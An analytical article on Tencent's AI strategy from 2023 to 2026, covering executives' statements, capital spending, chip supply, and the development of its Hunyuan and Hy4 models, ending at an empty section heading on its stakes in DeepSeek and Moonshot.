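# Tencent's AI strategy and capital spending in the words of Pony Ma and Martin Lau

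## Tencent's early caution on AI, 2023 to 2024

Tencent Holdings is a Chinese technology company based in Shenzhen. It owns WeChat (Weixin in mainland China), an app for messaging, payments, shopping and much else. WeChat had 1.4 billion monthly users in early 2026, according to AllMind AI's transcript, *TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. Tencent is also the world's biggest video game company, and it sells advertising, music and video subscriptions, financial services and cloud computing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2023 was about 155 billion yuan. Games brought in 30% of that, social networks 19%, advertising 16%, and payments, cloud and other business services 34%, according to *Tencent Holdings Ltd*, Alpha Spread's transcript of that quarter's earnings call. So Tencent used AI mostly to improve things it already sold.

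Three executives do most of the explaining for Tencent. Pony Ma (Ma Huateng), co-founder, chairman and chief executive, opens each earnings call with a short prepared overview and talks more freely at shareholder and staff meetings. Martin Lau (Lau Chi Ping), the president, took most of the analysts' AI questions in these years. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, usually covers games and advertising. Transcripts often mix up Lau and Mitchell. In Alpha Spread's *Tencent Holdings Ltd* transcript of the May 2024 call, for example, an answer credited to Lau includes the words "as Martin articulated", so Mitchell almost certainly gave it.

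### Financial and technical terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the value of the long-lived assets, such as servers, data centres and land, that a company adds in a period. Tencent divides it into operating capex, largely servers and chips, and non-operating capex, largely buildings and land. Capex payments are the cash a company pays for these assets in the period. Capex and payments can differ widely because a company may receive a server in one quarter and pay for it in another. In the first quarter of 2026, Tencent's capex was 31.9 billion yuan and its payments were 37 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion*.

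Tencent defines free cash flow as cash from operations minus payments for capex, media content and leases. Prepayments for computing capacity count in operating cash flow, so they reduce free cash flow but are never included in capex payments.

Tencent's preferred profit measure is non-IFRS operating profit, which departs from international accounting standards (IFRS) by leaving out certain non-cash items and the effects of acquisitions. In the third quarter of 2023, this adjusted profit rose 36%, while operating profit under IFRS fell 6%.

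On the November 2023 call, Lau called inference "a real variable cost" and said it made designing an AI assistant harder. Inference is running a finished model to answer users, and its cost grows with every question they ask. Training, which builds the model from data, is a large cost up front. Developers most often use chips called GPUs to train and run large AI models. They usually sell access to their models by the token, a small unit of text that is often a word or part of one, and they count both the text that goes in and the text that comes out.

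### The case for patience

Tencent first set out its thinking on ChatGPT-style products on 22 March 2023, just after Baidu, China's main search company, unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot. Tencent had just reported its first ever annual fall in revenue, as noted in KrASIA's *Tencent taps AI technology amid first annual revenue drop*. Lau told reporters and analysts that Tencent's strategy was to "do it right rather than do it in a rush". The transcript in AllMind AI's *Q4 2022 Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings Call* does not name the speaker, but Deng and Qu credited the answer to Lau in the *South China Morning Post*.

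The slogan reflected Lau's view that generative AI could add to Tencent's products but not easily replace them, because people use them mainly to reach other people, in chats and in games. Search is more exposed because its users are already putting their questions to a machine. By this reasoning, Baidu had good cause to hurry and Tencent didn't. Lau called AI an opportunity to build over time rather than a threat that needed an immediate response, and said Tencent had enough chips to create its model. Later on the same call, the analyst Robin Zhu asked whether AI would push costs up. An executive not named in the transcript said it would not change the company's new cost discipline.

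Ma made the better-known version of the case at the annual shareholder meeting on 17 May 2023. According to TMTPost's *Pony Ma*, Ma had at first seen AI as a once-in-a-decade opportunity, but had come to see it as one that appears every few hundred years, like electricity in the Industrial Revolution. Ma argued that over such a long span, showing a light bulb a month earlier matters less than groundwork on algorithms, computing power, data and, above all, uses for the technology. Deng and Jiang, in *China's Big Tech bosses take different business approaches towards generative AI*, quoted Ma's complaint that many companies were "in too much of a rush, trying to boost their share prices". They contrasted Ma's approach with that of Baidu and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, which were releasing new products quickly.

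Both accounts translate a report in the Chinese outlet The Paper, so the English wording varies a little. TMTPost put the meeting on a Thursday, while Deng and Jiang put it on a Wednesday. Wednesday fits Tencent's own record. Ma had said in March that Lau would leave the board at this meeting, and the company's annual report dates Lau's departure to 17 May, a Wednesday.

The analogy is a good argument for not worrying about launch dates, but a much weaker one for spending slowly, because Ma's own list of things to get right first includes computing power, which is expensive. Following the list literally would have meant buying a lot of GPUs, and Tencent had hardly started. Growth rates that John Lo, the chief financial officer, gave a year later imply that operating capex was only about 1 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2023, less than 1% of revenue. Non-operating capex, which covers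 land and buildings, was more than three times as much.

On the earnings call that same day, however, Ma said Tencent was investing in AI and cloud infrastructure and expected AI to be a "growth multiplier", according to AllMind AI's transcript, *Q1 2023 Tencent Holdings Limited Earnings Call*. The company had announced a high-performance computing cluster in April. Lau told analysts that Tencent was scaling up training of its model on data from across the internet, and that several product teams already had AI features planned.

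In the preface to Tencent's second Sustainable Social Value Report, Ma wrote that AI might raise human well-being to a new stage but could also "inflict huge pain" through radical change. Dao Insights quoted the preface in *Tencent chief warns of “huge pain” ahead as AI advances*. The article is undated but most likely appeared in August 2023, because it describes China's AI rules as finalised the month before and Tencent's model as still in internal testing. Li (2022) covered the previous report in May 2022, which is consistent with that date. Ma called in general terms for people-centred technology developed with wide consensus, but the quoted passages don't link his warning to the pace of Tencent's own work.

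### Hunyuan, the chip stock and the first uses

Tencent released Hunyuan, its own family of AI models, in September 2023, about six months after Ernie Bot. According to Pandaily's *Tencent CEO Pony Ma’s Annual Conference Speech Exposed*, the model had more than 100 billion parameters, the values set during training. By mid-November, a limited but growing number of people could use a Hunyuan chatbot inside WeChat. The model also summarised meetings in Tencent's video-conferencing app and drafted text in its document editor, and business customers could rent it through the cloud.

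In October 2023 the United States widened its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, and on the call of 15 November an analyst asked Lau how this would affect Tencent. Lau said the company had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China because it had been the first to order the H800, a version of Nvidia's leading chip made for the Chinese market. He said the stock would cover "at least a couple more generations" of Hunyuan, but the ban would limit Tencent's ability to rent such chips to cloud customers. Lau planned to move as much inference as possible to weaker chips, keep most of the strong ones for training, and look for Chinese suppliers. BusinessLIVE's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local* (2023) reported the same remarks.

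This sits oddly with the light bulb. Tencent could afford to be relaxed about chips in late 2023 precisely because it had been early in one respect, the H800 order. Patience works when you can buy the same thing later, and the export rules had just made that doubtful. Lo's spending plan on the same call shows how much depended on supply: operating capex in 2024 would stay at roughly 3% to 3.5% of revenue, plus about one percentage point if Tencent could get more GPUs. (The actual figure for 2024 came out far higher.)

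When explaining what the chips were for, Lau talked mostly about existing businesses. Hunyuan was helping advertisers make more and better-targeted ads, game studios produce artwork more cheaply, and programmers write code. Other AI models were choosing which ads and videos people saw. Tencent's filing for the quarter also listed larger models for ad targeting and a tool that makes ad images from a text prompt. A general AI assistant for consumers was at "a very, very early stage of concept design".

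Tencent had a decent reason to begin with advertising. Mitchell put the typical click-through rate, the share of people shown an ad who click on it, at around 1%. In May 2024 he argued that AI could double or triple the rate for a social network because it starts so low, while services that already get many clicks have less room to improve. Tencent's ad revenue grew 20% in the third quarter of 2023, but it's hard to say how much of that came from AI. The company had only begun selling ads in the feed of Video Accounts, WeChat's short-video service, in the third quarter of 2022, and views there had risen by more than half. Mitchell named AI as one of four sources of growth and gave no figure for its share.

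By 29 January 2024, when he spoke at a staff meeting in a Shenzhen stadium, Ma sounded relieved. "We can finally follow the pace of the first-tier companies," he said, as translated by Ye (2024) for Reuters. He said Tencent was not the leader but was "not too behind". His priority now was to use Hunyuan to make Tencent's businesses more efficient, and he saw less urgency in turning AI into separate products. He didn't expect a massive "AI-native" application, one built around AI from the start, to appear within the next one or two years.

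Lau took a similar view on the call of 14 May 2024, saying that everybody was trying out products but nobody had found a killer application, "with the exception of probably OpenAI". As late as November 2024, Tencent's management said that cloud revenue from AI training in China was not "exploding" as it was in the United States, NBC Washington reported.

Ma's forecast did not hold up well. In the second week of December 2025, just before the forecast's two years ended, Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's owner ByteDance, had 155 million weekly users in China. DeepSeek's chatbot had about 82 million, and Tencent's own, Yuanbao, had about 21 million. TMTPost's *Tencent's Pony Ma Finally Throws Down the Gauntlet in AI Battlefield* (2026) reports these counts from the research firm QuestMobile.

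### Whether arriving late still works

Tencent's experience gave it reason to think it could catch up. The investor Zhu Xiaohu, quoted by TMTPost, said in late 2025 that for 20 years Tencent had declined to burn money as an early entrant in new markets. He said it waited until a market had become clear, then used small product improvements and its enormous traffic to climb gradually from fifth or sixth place to first. Other companies paid for the failed experiments. Caution also protected WeChat, where a clumsy change could annoy more than a billion people.

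Live-video shopping is an example of this method. Chinese rivals had already built large businesses in it when an analyst asked about Tencent's plans in November 2023. Management replied that the "playbook is actually well developed": build an audience for short videos, move it to live streams, then bring in merchants and the tools they need. Tencent planned to follow these steps in order, then add features rivals lacked, such as the shops merchants already ran inside WeChat. AllMind AI's *Q3 2023 Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings Call* mistakenly attributes management's answer to an analyst.

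But the habit had failed in games, Tencent's flagship business. Ma was pleased about AI in his January 2024 speech, but in the same speech he said Tencent had been resting on its laurels in games while competitors kept producing new hits. Ye named *Genshin Impact*, from the studio miHoYo, and *Eggy Party*, from NetEase. Tencent's huge audience hadn't prevented its competitors' success, and its own new games had done worse than it hoped.

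The objection specific to AI is that companies that invest early in large models gain an advantage. TMTPost compared the models to high-speed railways, where you have to lay the track long before anyone needs the train. More computing power, broader data and better researchers make a stronger model. That model attracts users, whose data and money help to improve the next one, so the lead grows. A company that waits for the market to become clear may lack what it needs to catch up, none of which it can get quickly.

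I would split this objection in two, and only one half of it is convincing.

The part about users looks weak, because a late app can still attract them. Alibaba's Qianwen chatbot launched well after Yuanbao and was quickly catching up with it in late 2025. The part about infrastructure is much stronger, because chips take time to buy and install even when no government forbids the sale, and experienced researchers are scarce. It also fits what Ma told shareholders in May 2023, when he put computing power and data ahead of an early launch. Tencent was late with both its products and its infrastructure, and in January 2026 Ma admitted that the company had moved slowly and that its AI infrastructure was a weak spot.

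## The jump in capital spending and the efficiency claims after DeepSeek, 2024 to 2025

Tencent started catching up on infrastructure in 2024. Its capital spending rose from 23.9 billion yuan in 2023 to 76.8 billion in 2024, according to Tencent's *Annual Report 2024*, or from 4% of revenue to 12%. Lau told reporters that it rose from $3.4 billion to $10.7 billion, according to RTÉ's *Tencent to boost AI spending in 2025 after beating Q4 estimates*.

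The growth rates Lo gave during 2025 imply that operating capex in 2024 was about 63 billion yuan, or between 9% and 10% of revenue. That is more than twice the highest share he had planned for in November 2023.

### A very large fourth quarter

Nearly half of Tencent's 2024 capex came in the last three months of the year. The company spent 23.1 billion yuan in the first half, about as much as in all of 2023, then 17.1 billion in the third quarter and 36.6 billion in the fourth. Lo counted 34.9 billion of the fourth-quarter spending as operating capex, mainly GPUs and servers, and the rest went mostly on building data centres.

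Lau explained the purchases on the results call of 19 March 2025, transcribed in Tencent's *TCEHY Q4 2024 Earnings Call*. He said Tencent had been keeping more and more of its GPUs for itself, first for advertising and model training and later to answer users' questions in Yuanbao and WeChat. This left fewer to rent to cloud customers and slowed cloud growth. He said the new chips were for both inference and the cloud. Jiemian's *Tencent reports robust 2024 results with strong Q4, doubling down on AI* attributed the surge largely to inference.

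Not all of the year's increase was for AI. A purchase of land-use rights raised non-operating capex to roughly 8 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2024.

Tencent paid out 39.0 billion yuan in cash for capex in the fourth quarter, 2.4 billion more than the capex it recorded. The 39 billion yuan in RTÉ's report matches the payments, not the recorded capex. Tencent's operations brought in 54.0 billion yuan. After the capex payments, 8.5 billion for media content and 2.0 billion for leases, free cash flow was 4.5 billion, down 87% from a year earlier.

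Lo later explained that Tencent usually has 60 days to pay its server suppliers. When purchases are rising fast, that delay should keep payments below capex, so Tencent had probably paid for some equipment in advance. The delay is easier to see in the third quarter of 2025, when capex fell to 13 billion yuan but payments were about 20 billion, because Tencent was still paying for servers from the busier second quarter.

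### What Lau and Mitchell said in March 2025

On the March call, Lau said capex would rise again in 2025, to a "low-teens percentage" of revenue. He didn't give an amount, and estimates varied. Morningstar (2025) estimated about 90 billion yuan, while Jiemian thought spending could exceed 100 billion. Fortune (2025) put it at more than $10 billion, which would be hardly any increase over 2024.

However, Mitchell also said that Tencent and others were now getting "much higher productivity" in training from the GPUs they already had, and did not need to add more "at the pace previously expected". In 2024 Tencent had expected to need more GPUs for every new generation of large language models, but DeepSeek's breakthroughs had put an end to that, he said, according to Data Center Dynamics (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had startled the industry in January with a cheaply trained model.

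Mitchell's remarks and Lau's guidance can both be true, though Data Center Dynamics reported the remarks as Tencent slowing its deployment of GPUs. Mitchell was talking about training, and about buying fewer GPUs than Tencent had once expected to need, which could still be more than it bought the year before. Lau was talking about the whole budget, much of which was now going to inference. DeepSeek had increased Tencent's inference needs. Yuanbao, which now offered DeepSeek's reasoning model alongside Tencent's own, had 20 times as many daily users in March as in February.

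Tencent bought its 36.6 billion yuan of equipment in the last quarter of 2024, before DeepSeek's January announcement. It had therefore already bought many new chips before it learned whatever it did from DeepSeek.

Mitchell also explained why Chinese companies were spending less than American ones. Microsoft expected to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in a year, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. He said the Chinese companies were "generally prioritizing efficiency and utilization", meaning they tried to keep their GPUs busy and get more out of each one. That may well be true, but low spending is poor evidence for it, since US export rules also stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips. Useful evidence would be the share of time Tencent's GPUs were busy, or the computing power it took to train a model of a given quality before and after DeepSeek,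 but Mitchell's quoted remarks include neither.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek said it had trained a model comparable to those of OpenAI and Meta on less advanced chips, for about $5.6 million. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that this was the cost of a single training run and left out all the research runs. Developers usually test many designs and data mixes before choosing one to train in full. Investigations were also under way into whether DeepSeek had used more advanced GPUs than it said.

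The $5.6 million is a different kind of cost from the billions that large technology companies were spending, though some people compared the two and concluded that the billions were a waste. The cost of one training run covers only the time the chips spend on it, whereas capex includes the full price of chips that a company will use for years on many jobs. The training cost also excludes inference, and a company whose cheap model becomes popular may need more GPUs than before.

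DeepSeek's figure is decent evidence that a skilled team can do a final training run cheaply, but much weaker evidence about the GPU needs of a company like Tencent, which has more than a billion users and a cloud business.

### Stockpiles and smaller clusters

Between the March and May calls, the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules. According to Caixin Global's *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025), new US guidance issued just before the call of 14 May 2025 treated Huawei's most advanced AI chips as likely to breach US export controls, which made the obvious Chinese substitute riskier to use.

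In Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Lau told analysts that the company had "a pretty strong stockpile of chips" and explained how it would use them. Advertising and content recommendation came first because the chips earned money immediately in those areas. Training Tencent's own models came next and needed the best chips. Inference was the largest need and was growing fast, since reasoning models and agents use many more tokens to complete a task. Lau thought Tencent also had the most ways to save on inference. Renting GPUs to cloud customers was a lower priority while the chips were scarce.

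On training, Lau said Tencent had begun to move away from what American companies call the scaling law, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power, more data and larger size. He described it as requiring ever-larger training clusters. Tencent had recently got "very good training results" from a smaller cluster, he said, and saw a lot of potential in post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run, which doesn't necessarily need a huge cluster. He therefore expected the existing high-end chips to last "for a few more generations" of models. He had said much the same about Tencent's stock of H800 chips in November 2023, before the company tripled its capex.

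For inference, Lau proposed better software, smaller models for simpler jobs, and other kinds of chips, whether Chinese or legally imported. He said Tencent should spend more time on software "rather than just force buying GPUs", and that doubling inference efficiency is as good as doubling the number of GPUs.

The arithmetic is right, but it was only an illustration, and Lau didn't say that Tencent had doubled anything. He also didn't say how small the smaller cluster was, which model Tencent had trained on it, or how that model compared with one trained on a larger cluster. Investors therefore couldn't use his remarks to estimate how many GPUs Tencent no longer needed. His claims are still quite plausible, because smaller models cost less to run and companies short of chips have a strong reason to write better software.

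Mitchell said on the same call that, with AI, the click-through rate on "certain" Tencent ad space had risen from the usual 1% or so towards 3%. This figure doesn't separate the effect of AI from anything else that might have changed. It also measures what Tencent gained from using GPUs rather than how few GPUs it could manage with.

### How Tencent missed its target

Tencent's capital spending was ahead of its guidance at first, reaching 27.5 billion yuan, or 15% of revenue, in the first quarter of 2025. Spending then fell in each of the next two quarters.

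| Period | Capex (billion yuan) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23.9 | 3.9% |
| 2024 | 76.8 | 11.6% |
| Q4 2024 | 36.6 | 21.2% |
| Q1 2025 | 27.5 | 15.3% |
| Q2 2025 | 19.1 | 10.4% |
| Q3 2025 | 13.0 | 6.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 19.6 | 10.1% |
| 2025 | 79.2 | 10.5% |

By August, Beijing as well as Washington had become an obstacle to the chip supply. Nvidia had reached a deal with President Trump that let it sell AI chips in China again, but within weeks China's internet regulator ordered Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance to suspend their purchases, according to *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns* (Liu, 2025).

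"We have not revised our full year CapEx target yet," Lau said on the call of 13 August 2025, according to Tencent's *TCEHY Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He had no definite answer on whether American chips could be imported, but said Tencent had enough chips for training and many options for inference. The target already looked difficult. Reaching 13% of the year's eventual revenue would have required spending about 51 billion yuan in the second half, more than Tencent had spent in the first.

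On the same call, Robin Zhu, an analyst at Bernstein, asked why Tencent didn't put much more capital into its AI apps. Lau replied that Tencent was already increasing its spending but had to be "spending smartly" and at the right tempo, instead of going all in on chips, staff and marketing. This is the best evidence that Tencent was holding back on purpose, though nearly all of the detail in his answer was about marketing. Lau didn't want to promote ima, an experimental AI product, before Tencent had worked out what people would use it for, and he wanted to improve Yuanbao before paying to bring in more users.

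On 13 November 2025, Lo lowered the guidance, saying capex for the year would be below the earlier range but still above 2024's. Third-quarter capex had fallen 24% from a year earlier and 32% from the previous quarter (Trivium China, *Tencent blames chip supply for lower AI spending*, 2025).

Alex Yao of JPMorgan asked whether the cut reflected the supply of chips, a new strategy or lower expectations of token use. A Tencent executive attributed it to chip supply and ruled out the other two: "It is indeed a change in terms of the AI chip availability." The machine-made transcript in Tencent's *Q3 2025 Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) credits this answer to Mitchell. GMT8 Press' *Tencent lowers its 2025 capital expenditure guidance due to AI chip shortage* (2025) credits it to Lau, which is more likely because Lau normally took the AI questions.

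A Morgan Stanley analyst asked whether Tencent risked losing the market for AI apps by spending too little. Lau said Tencent had enough GPUs for its own use, but the GPU shortage was limiting cloud revenue, according to Sun in TMTPost. Tencent served itself first, so its cloud customers bore most of the shortage.

Tencent's capex in 2025 was 79.2 billion yuan, or 10.5% of its revenue of 751.8 billion, according to its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). Capex at 13% of revenue would have been about 98 billion, nearly 19 billion more than Tencent spent. Even a generous reading of "low teens" as 11% would have required 83 billion. Capex rose, as Lo had promised, but only by 3%, while revenue grew 14%.

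### Efficiency, restraint or shortage

A chip shortage is the best explanation for the missed target. When Lau met reporters on 18 March 2026, Tencent acknowledged that chip export restrictions had held back its 2025 spending, which was below internal expectations, according to Reuters' *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026* (2026). The timing is consistent with this, because capex fell after the H20 restrictions and was lowest in the quarter when China's regulator stepped in. Blaming only American export rules would overlook the regulator's role.

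There is some reason to doubt that a chip shortage explains why Tencent spent less than it promised. A company in that position would rather blame its suppliers than its own caution. Lau had also said that Tencent could use other chips for inference, so the shortage may have been of the chips it wanted, on terms it liked, rather than of chips altogether. But Tencent gave the same explanation in November and again in March, and it made the unflattering admission to investors that the shortage was costing it cloud revenue.

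Efficiency doesn't explain the shortfall nearly as well. If better software had made the extra GPUs unnecessary, Tencent could have said so in November and presented the lower spending as good news, as Mitchell had more or less done in March. Instead it said its strategy and its expectations of token use were unchanged. Tencent had also set the target after DeepSeek's breakthrough, on the same call where Mitchell described the savings, so the savings he knew about should already have been in the plan.

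Restraint explains why Tencent's plan wasn't larger to begin with. At 13% of revenue, Tencent would have spent roughly $14 billion in 2025, while Alibaba's plan averaged nearly $18 billion a year. Morningstar called Tencent's guidance more measured than Alibaba's and more focused on returns. Tencent could have afforded more. It spent about 73 billion yuan buying back its own shares in 2025, almost as much as its capex, and still finished the year with 107 billion yuan more in cash and deposits than it owed.

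Efficiency may still have helped Tencent cope with the shortage, but it's hard to know how much, because its stock of equipment was growing at the same time. Capex in the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 came to 64 billion yuan, over two and a half times the total for 2023. The book value of Tencent's property, plant and equipment, which includes its servers, rose from 80 billion yuan to 150 billion during 2025. With that much new hardware, Tencent could have had enough GPUs for its own needs even if its software hadn't improved.

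## Tencent's own models, outside models and the admission of being slow, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025 Tencent added a DeepSeek model to its chatbot, Yuanbao, alongside its own Hunyuan, which improved the chatbot without waiting for a better Hunyuan. DeepSeek had released its models as open source, so any company could run them on its own servers. Tencent also used them in WeChat search and in a virtual assistant that teaches players to shoot in *Peacekeeper Elite*, one of its two biggest games, according to Bloomberg's *Tencent quickens AI spending after sales grew fastest since 2023* (2025). Yuanbao briefly became the most downloaded free iPhone app in China.

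Ma told reporters in March 2025 that this was a "dual-core technical strategy" and compared it to Tencent's games business. The company publishes both its own games and games licensed from other studios, which Ma said complement each other.

The comparison works well for speed. Tencent could offer a leading reasoning model within about two months of DeepSeek's breakthrough, just as a publisher can offer a hit game without spending years making it. Tencent also avoided the cost of training the model, though it still had to pay for inference.

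The comparison with game licensing works less well for Tencent's dependence on DeepSeek. A publisher normally has the sole right to sell a licensed game in its market, but anyone can offer an open model, including Tencent's rivals and DeepSeek itself. In QuestMobile's count for December 2025, DeepSeek's own app had about four times as many weekly users as Yuanbao, and Doubao had more than seven times as many. Tencent can keep using the models it has already downloaded, but DeepSeek could decide not to release its next one openly.

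Developing Hunyuan reduces that risk, lets Tencent fit the model to its own products and keeps the skill of training large models inside the company. But Tencent has to pay for researchers, use scarce training chips and wait longer for results. If people in Yuanbao mostly choose DeepSeek, Hunyuan's developers learn less from users, and managers may be tempted to give the chips to someone else. A company that stopped training models for a year or two could find it very hard to start again. Tencent kept training models, but by early 2026 its leaders were openly saying they had needed to rebuild Hunyuan.

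### The January 2026 staff meeting

Ma began his speech at the staff meeting on 26 January 2026 by telling employees to keep to Tencent's own pace. He said that every company has different genes and that Tencent's style is to advance steadily, according to 吴's (2026) *Securities Times* report, *马化腾:希望元宝重现2015年微信红包时刻*. But he also admitted that Tencent had moved slowly. TMTPost reported that management had realised during the previous year's changes that infrastructure might be the core of the problem. Ma called AI the only Tencent business currently worth heavy investment.

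Ma had already put computing power ahead of early launches in his light bulb argument, so his admission amounted more to saying that Tencent had neglected part of its plan than that the plan was wrong.

Tencent had also become much less patient about Yuanbao. The day before the meeting, it announced that the app would give away 1 billion yuan in cash for the Chinese New Year. Ma hoped to repeat the success of 2015, when WeChat gave away 500 million yuan during the New Year television gala and attracted many users to its payment service. He also announced Yuanbao Pai, a feature that adds the chatbot to a group of friends. An internal tester told TMTPost that the chatbot was sociable but tended to forget complicated instructions.

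### WeChat and ByteDance's phone

Ma said WeChat's AI integration "appears relatively slow" because Tencent won't build a single central entry point for AI and wants users to decide when and where it becomes active. *Tencent’s Ma Praises Alibaba’s Qwen Integration, Pulls Up ByteDance’s Doubao Phone* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Ma praised Alibaba for connecting its Qwen assistant to all its services, but doubted that everyone wants an all-in-one package.

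This is a sensible way to treat an app that people use mainly to talk to each other. It also suits the businesses that run mini programs, the small apps inside WeChat, because one central assistant could decide which of them a customer sees. But by March 2026 Tencent was developing a WeChat agent to operate mini programs for users, according to Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans): Sees clear opportunity to ramp up AI investment* (2026). That will make the principle harder to keep, because an agent that picks the shop and places the order is close to being a central entry point.

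ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched a phone whose Doubao assistant could operate other apps, including WeChat, from within the operating system. Ma objected to recording people's screens and uploading the recordings to the cloud, which he called "extremely unsafe and irresponsible".

The risk is real, since a WeChat screen shows messages from people who never agreed to share them with ByteDance. Tencent also had a business reason to object, because ByteDance would control the first point of contact for people who used WeChat through its assistant. WeChat quickly restricted the phone's access. Later that year Tencent gave its own Hy4 model the ability to operate graphical interfaces, which usually involves reading the screen. Ma's objection is therefore much more convincing as a demand for proper permission and data protection than as a case against agents that read screens.

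### Rebuilding the Hunyuan team

Tencent reorganised its model research at least twice in 2025. In May, according to the business school IMD, it created one department for language models and another for multimodal models, which also handle images and other media. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, joined in the summer and became chief AI scientist in the office of the chief executive and president. By the end of the year Tencent had set up three more departments, for AI infrastructure, AI data and a data computing platform. These pooled researchers, data and computing power that the business groups had held separately.

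Ma said Tencent had recruited more AI specialists after Yao arrived and had the Hunyuan and Yuanbao teams design their work together. Under Yao, the Hunyuan team also stopped chasing benchmark rankings, according to Yicai's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*. That was probably wise, because a team can raise its scores by training for the tests without making the model much more useful.

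Ma was blunter at the shareholder meeting on 13 May 2026. Asked whether Tencent lagged in AI, he said that a year earlier the company believed it had caught the boat, but the boat turned out to have a leak. Tencent could now stand on board but not yet sit down, he said, according to Yicai Global.

A year earlier, Lau had been telling analysts that Tencent had a strong stock of chips and was getting very good training results from a smaller cluster. Any investor who took this to mean that Hunyuan was in good shape was mistaken. Lau may have been right on both points, because a company can have enough chips and still organise its data and researchers badly.

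### One race or many

On the results call of 18 March 2026, Gary Yu of Morgan Stanley asked why Tencent expected to catch up. He said that even latecomers in the United States with plenty of computing power, talent and data were finding it very difficult to do so.

Lau replied that catching up would be hard if AI were a single race, but that it was "a world of many, many races", according to Tencent's call transcript. He said everybody thought at first that AI meant chatbots, but then came coding, then models for images and other media, and then OpenClaw, an agent that can use the tools and files on a person's computer. He said each new field gave latecomers a chance to "innovate from behind", and that he was less worried about being late than about not innovating fast enough.

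This works only if the races are fairly separate, and among products they are. A company with a mediocre chatbot can still make a very good office agent, and Tencent has WeChat, payments, security and cloud services to build on. WorkBuddy, the office agent it launched that month, soon became far more successful than one would have expected from Yuanbao's distant third place.

Chatbots, coding tools and office agents all need a strong model, and the same chips, data and researchers help improve it for all three. A company that lacks them is therefore at a disadvantage in all three. Lau partly accepted this when he said that "fundamental capability" was important, but the strengths he then listed would help Tencent distribute an AI product more than train a model.

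But if scale favoured early leaders as strongly as TMTPost's railway comparison implied, Hunyuan should have kept falling behind.

### From Hunyuan 3.0 to Hy4

Lau said on the March call that Hunyuan 3.0, then in internal testing, was a bigger step up from 2.0 than 2.0 had been from 1.0. Tencent planned to launch it in April, according to Caixin's *Tencent to Launch Hunyuan 3.0 in April, Build WeChat AI Agent* (2026). By the May shareholder meeting, Tencent had released a preview named Hy3, which Ma said led models of the same size, a modest claim since it left out larger models. The full Hy3 followed on 6 July, according to a headline listed beside The Standard's *Tencent considers investing in Skydance's Warner Bros Discovery deal*.

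Tencent released a preview of Hy4 on 28 August. The model has 770 billion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheaper to run than its size suggests, according to Tencent (2026). It can take in more than a million tokens at once. Tencent released the finished Hy4 on 4 November. It was the same size but had much more training and could interpret images, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). On 20 November Tencent let developers download the model's weights, the parameter values they need to run it themselves, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

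The best outside evidence on Hy4 is its place in Agent Arena, a ranking by the evaluation platform Arena. Users give agents long, real tasks, and Arena scores the models on task success, user satisfaction and reliable tool use. On 6 November Tencent ranked fifth among laboratories and Hy4 was the highest-ranked Chinese model, but it was only 13th among individual models, as 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4拿下Arena中国模型第一，实验室排名全球第五但单模型列第13* (2026) pointed out. The laboratories ahead of Tencent each had several stronger models.

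Hy4's median cost was $0.57 a task, compared with about $1.47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Every model in the ranking that scored higher than Hy4 also cost more.

These rankings can change within weeks. The Hy4 preview had earlier ranked tenth with a score of +5.4%, at $0.26 a task, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4即将发布* (2026). In Arena's later comparison, the preview scored +1.1% and ranked 25th. The finished Hy4 matched the preview's earlier score of +5.4% but ranked only 13th. Tencent had improved the model, but its cost per task had roughly doubled and its rivals had improved too.

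In Tencent's internal evaluations, Hy4's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, was 7.2%, down from 12.95% for the preview. Tencent also reported that errors from unsupported assumptions fell from 23.1% to 5.6%. These figures don't show how Hy4 compares with other companies' models, because hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions asked.

Tencent also organised a blind test in which 213 finance professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions, judged models on 579 real tasks. Hy4 scored 3.04, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 2.97, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 2.68 each. Because the test was blind, it is better evidence than the hallucination rates. Still, Tencent had trained Hy4 specifically for financial analysis, and it beat DeepSeek's model by only 0.07 points. Developers also tend to use the name "Flash" for their smaller, cheaper models.

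Tencent released its own flash model, Hy4 flash, on 16 November. It has 224 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token. Tencent rates it slightly above the Hy4 preview overall. On WorkIndex, an internal Tencent test, it cost one-thirteenth as much per task as the preview and one-twentieth as much as Hy4.

Using about a quarter as many parameters per token explains only part of that saving over the preview. Shorter reasoning probably explains much of the rest. In a Reddit Q&A on 21 November, the Hunyuan team acknowledged that Hy4 "overthinks" and said it had trained the flash version to reason more briefly. The team also wanted to improve Hy4's creative writing and readability.

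Hunyuan's progress is some evidence against the strong version of the scale argument, because Tencent had the top Chinese model in at least one serious ranking less than a year and a half after Yao joined. But Tencent got there largely by hiring better researchers, rebuilding its infrastructure and training more, as believers in scale recommend. The Hunyuan team expects its next model to be much larger and, when asked on Reddit about chip restrictions, said it was getting the most out of the resources it had. Lau was right that a latecomer could catch up with its Chinese rivals, though his "many races" argument explains WorkBuddy better than it explains Hy4.

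### Stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot

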